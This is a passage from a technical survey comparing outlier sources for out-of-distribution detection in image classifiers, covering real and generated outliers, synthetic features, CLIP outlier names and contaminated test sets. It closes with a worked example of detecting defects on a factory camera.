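On Tiny ImageNet, the generated images add 4.9 points to one network and 3.8 to the other, more than either set of real photographs adds. They also raise AUROC on house numbers by about six points, although they resemble CIFAR-100 rather than house numbers. This supports the idea that training on outliers near the edge of the normal data can also help detect outliers farther from it. It is less certain which of the two real sets helps more, because they differ by only 0.2 points on Tiny ImageNet with the Wide-ResNet, and the results don't include a spread over repeated runs.

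The experiment shows that good generated outliers can beat real ones drawn from only a few categories. House numbers are a single category, and CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. CIFAR-10 had also proved a poor source of training outliers for CIFAR-100 in 2018. Mukhoti and colleagues didn't include a broad collection of photographs. When Hendrycks and colleagues added one to the training of a network that had already been trained with GAN images, detection improved considerably.

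### Broad real outliers against synthetic features

For the broad OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, three times with each method. For the CIFAR detectors, the training outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes, chosen to exclude Tiny ImageNet classes and anything related to CIFAR. For ImageNet-200, which contains 200 of the thousand ImageNet-1k classes, the outliers came from the other 800.

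| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, maximum probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| No outliers, energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 | 90.9 |
| Synthetic features (VOS) | 87.7 | 90.8 | 80.9 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| Real outliers (outlier exposure) | 94.8 | 96.0 | 88.3 | 81.4 | 84.8 | 89.0 |

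The values are AUROC in percent. The near outliers for each CIFAR dataset are the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet.

VOS trains the energy, so the second row is its proper baseline. Compared with that row, its synthetic features add at most 0.1 points on near outliers and make a noticeable difference on far outliers only with CIFAR-100. Training with real outliers beats VOS by about seven points on near outliers for both CIFAR datasets. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because each method keeps the settings from its authors' code where possible, but different settings are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

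On ImageNet-200, the advantage of real outliers almost disappears. Compared with using a plain classifier's maximum probability as the score, outlier exposure gains 1.5 points of AUROC on near outliers and loses 1.1 on far ones. RegMixup, which trains on blends of normal images and uses no outliers, gets about half of that gain on near outliers, reaching 84.1%. It also improves far-outlier detection and classification accuracy, while outlier exposure lowers both. NPOS, the other method with synthetic features, reaches 94.5% on far outliers but only 79.4% on near ones. Most of its result on far outliers may come from how it scores images, since a nearest-neighbour score on an ordinary network reaches 93.2%.

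According to Zhang and colleagues, the results differ between datasets because outlier exposure helps mainly when the test outliers resemble the training outliers. The 597 classes used as training outliers for CIFAR come from the same collection as Tiny ImageNet, one of the test sets. The network may therefore have learned partly to distinguish shrunken ImageNet photographs from CIFAR photographs, whatever they show. It can't use that cue on ImageNet-200, where normal images and training outliers come from the same collection. If this is correct, the 1.5 points are a better estimate of how much the network learns about content from the outliers. But the near average for CIFAR combines two test sets, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from Tiny ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 also has more varied test outliers.

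These figures can be compared, with caution, with Mukhoti and colleagues' results for generated images. Their images raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet by 3.8 points for both networks. The 597 real classes raised the same average by 8.0 points for the ResNet-18, which started at a similar level. Part of the difference could again arise because the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet come from the same source.

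Zhang and colleagues did not run outlier exposure on the full ImageNet-1k. They say that training outliers that don't overlap with the test outliers are hard to find for that dataset, and that no method trained with outlier data had yet shown success at that scale. Fewer kinds of real outlier remain for training and testing when the normal data cover more kinds of image.

### True names against guessed names

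Outlier names allow a cleaner comparison because they require no training. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight CLIP-type models on their 655 outliers from the ImageNet-1k validation set. For most lists of outlier names, they changed only the list and kept NegLabel's score, which is the share of an image's total similarity that falls on the normal names.

| Outlier names | Number of names | FPR95, mean of eight models | FPR95, small original CLIP | FPR95, best model |
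|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, best of seven scores | 0 | 77.8 | 87.0 | 71.8 |
| Dictionary words unlike the normal classes | 5,000 | 74.6 | 80.2 | 68.9 |
| Outlier categories from a language model (EOE) | 500 | 70.2 | 79.7 | 64.6 |
| Close relatives of each normal class, from a language model | about 19,600 | 58.6 | 73.4 | 51.3 |
| True names | 522 | 13.8 | 33.6 | 6.0 |

All values except the number of names are percentages. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted as normal.

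The models can separate most of these outliers from normal images when given the outliers' true names. The best guessed names close only 30% of the gap between using no names and using the true ones. Adding dictionary words to the language model's list leaves the mean at 58.8%. The names need to be close to the normal classes, but dictionary words are chosen for being unlike every normal class, so they are unlikely to name an outlier such as a fish that annotators once mistook for an electric ray.

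When outliers are very different from the normal data, guessed outlier names work about as well as the true ones. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) introduced EOE, the method in the third row of the table. EOE asks a language model for categories that look similar to the normal ones, and lowers an image's score when one of those categories matches it well. With birds, cars, food and pets as normal data and scenes as outliers, FPR95 averaged 2.7% for MCM, which uses only the normal names, 0.17% with guessed names and 0.12% with true names. However, this test is too easy to separate the methods, because taking the largest similarity to a normal name already gave 0.33%.

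These experiments compare names only with other names, not with outlier images. The selection of the 655 images also favours names, because Rozumnyi and colleagues included only images whose content annotators could agree on, and left out 980 that they couldn't resolve. Every outlier in the test therefore has a name, unlike a strange stain on a metal surface.

### Normal images among the test outliers

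A comparison under fixed conditions can still go wrong if the test outliers contain objects from the normal classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the usual ImageNet-1k outlier sets for objects from the thousand normal classes.

| Test set | Images with a normal object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
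| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some errors come from overlapping labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1k. Others depend on the individual photograph, such as a zebra filed under "striped" in Textures, or a pole beside an otherwise empty desert road.

These errors penalise good detectors. In one of the examples from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a vision transformer recognises the pole and confidently accepts the photograph, which the test counts as a mistake. A weaker network overlooks the pole, has low confidence and gets credit for rejecting the image. If a share $c$ of the test set contains normal objects, the measured FPR95 is

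$$c\,a+(1-c)\,f$$

where $a$ is the share of those normal images that the detector accepts, and $f$ is its true error rate on real outliers. Take $c=0.6$, roughly the value for Places, and two invented detectors. The better one accepts 80% of the normal images and 10% of the real outliers, which gives 52%. The worse one accepts 50% and 30%, which gives 42% and puts it ahead. A perfect detector that accepts 95% of the normal images would score 57%.

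The published corrections show this effect in a milder form. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the maximum softmax probability with the Mahalanobis distance on the same vision transformer. Removing the normal images from the Places sample lowered FPR95 by 19.6 points for the maximum softmax probability and 26.3 for the Mahalanobis distance. On Species, the reductions were 25.6 and 33.2 points. Each correction widened the gap between the two methods by about seven points without changing their order. Detectors with closer FPR95 values could switch order.

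Many of the results for text outliers on ImageNet-1k, which are averages over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, are that close. HFTT's lead over MCM, for example, was about two points of AUROC. Contamination could also favour some sources over others. A detector trained on scene photographs that include hayfields learns to reject hay, so it scores higher on a test set with the same error.

The ImageNet-200 results have a different problem. Most of the ImageNet-1k objects in SSB-hard, one of the two near test sets, probably belong to the 800 classes outside ImageNet-200. These images are genuine outliers, but they show the same kinds of object as the training outliers. Outlier exposure gained only 1.5 points even though this overlap should make it look better than it is.

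A clean test set isn't necessarily hard. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested a strong classifier, using the best score for each test set. Its FPR95 was 12.2% on the cleaned samples from eleven older test sets, 16.9% on NINCO (which Bitterwolf and colleagues built by checking every image), and 65.0% on the 655 outliers from inside ImageNet-1k.

### What each source needs and how well it is tested

| Source | What it needs | Outside knowledge | Evidence that it matches real outliers |
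|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | A few hundred images or more | The photographs themselves | The standard for the other rows, but poor on factory defects |
| A few real examples of expected outliers | About ten photographs and a pretrained network | The pretraining images | Strong for the same kinds of outlier; untested for new kinds |
| True names | A complete list of outliers and a model such as CLIP | Web captions and advance knowledge of the outliers | Moderate for everyday objects, from a rough comparison with a few images per class |
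| Guessed names | Normal class names, a language model or dictionary, and CLIP | Web captions and general text | Close to true names on far outliers, well behind on near ones; untested against images |
| Sentences | Outlier texts and CLIP | Web captions | Moderate for everyday photographs; untested for defects |
| Edited normal images | Normal images and a suitable edit | The engineer's idea of likely outliers | Untested |
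| Synthetic features | Normal images, usually in several classes | None | Weak: far behind on near outliers for CIFAR, mixed on ImageNet-200 |
| Generated images | A GAN trained on normal images, or a diffusion model | Little for the GAN, a web collection for the diffusion model | GAN images beat narrow real sets but not broad ones; untested for diffusion images |

"Untested" means that the experiments described so far don't make this comparison, not that nobody has made it.

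### A factory camera with twenty defects

Suppose an engineer has 2,000 photographs of intact metal brackets on a production line and 20 of defective ones, and nobody has named or sorted the defects.

Random photographs are a poor choice here, because using them as outliers worked far worse on MVTec-AD than specialised methods that use no collected outliers. The engineer should start with one of those methods and use the 20 defects to see what it misses.

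The defects can also serve as training outliers. Following Fort and colleagues, the engineer would compute features with a pretrained network, treat all the defects as a single class, and repeat each one 100 times to balance the two classes. This should help the detector find more defects of the same kinds but could make it worse at finding new kinds, so its score should supplement the specialised method's score.

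The true names of the defects aren't available, but a language model could suggest words such as "scratch", "dent" or "burr". It takes a few minutes to check whether CLIP gives the defective brackets a higher similarity to these words than it gives the intact ones. It probably doesn't, because web captions rarely mention such details. Diffusion images have a similar limitation. Among the methods that synthesize features, GCOS did better than VOS on factory defects, but that test had seven products to tell apart and this camera records only one.

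Edited images suit this case better, even though the table has no evidence for them. The 20 photographs show what the defects look like, so the engineer can choose edits that imitate them, or cut out the damaged areas and paste them onto images of intact brackets. A model trained on these images could learn to detect the pasted edges instead of the defects, as can happen with CutPaste's straight edges, so it should be tested on real defects.

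That test has to use different kinds of defect for training and testing. The engineer can sort the 20 photographs by appearance, without naming the defects, into groups such as thin lines, dark spots and bent edges. The engineer then trains the detector with all but one group, tests it on the group left out, and repeats this for each group. This measures whether the detector catches a kind of defect it wasn't trained on. A random split would put scratches in both the training and test sets, and so would measure only whether the detector recognises more scratches.

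Even so, 20 defects give only a rough answer. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that the standard error of a measured error rate is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ test outliers, which is about 2 points for their 655 images and 11 points for 20 defects. If the detector catches 18 of the 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. A difference of a few points between pasted scratches and synthetic features could easily be due to chance, so the engineer should keep adding new defects to the test as the line produces them.

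The intact photographs also need checking, because some may contain defects that nobody noticed, much as the ImageNet-1k validation set contained 655 outliers. Looking through the photographs with the highest outlier scores is a quick way to find these defects. The test should also include intact brackets under different lighting, because a detector that mistakes a change in lighting for a defect could stop the line unnecessarily. When Zhang and colleagues added damaged, restyled and newly collected images of the normal classes to the normal test data for ImageNet-1k, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability on near outliers fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

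Finally, the engineer should try plain black, white and grey images, which a broken or covered camera might produce. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a detector using the Mahalanobis distance with a modern convolutional network trained only on ImageNet-1k classified all of them as normal.
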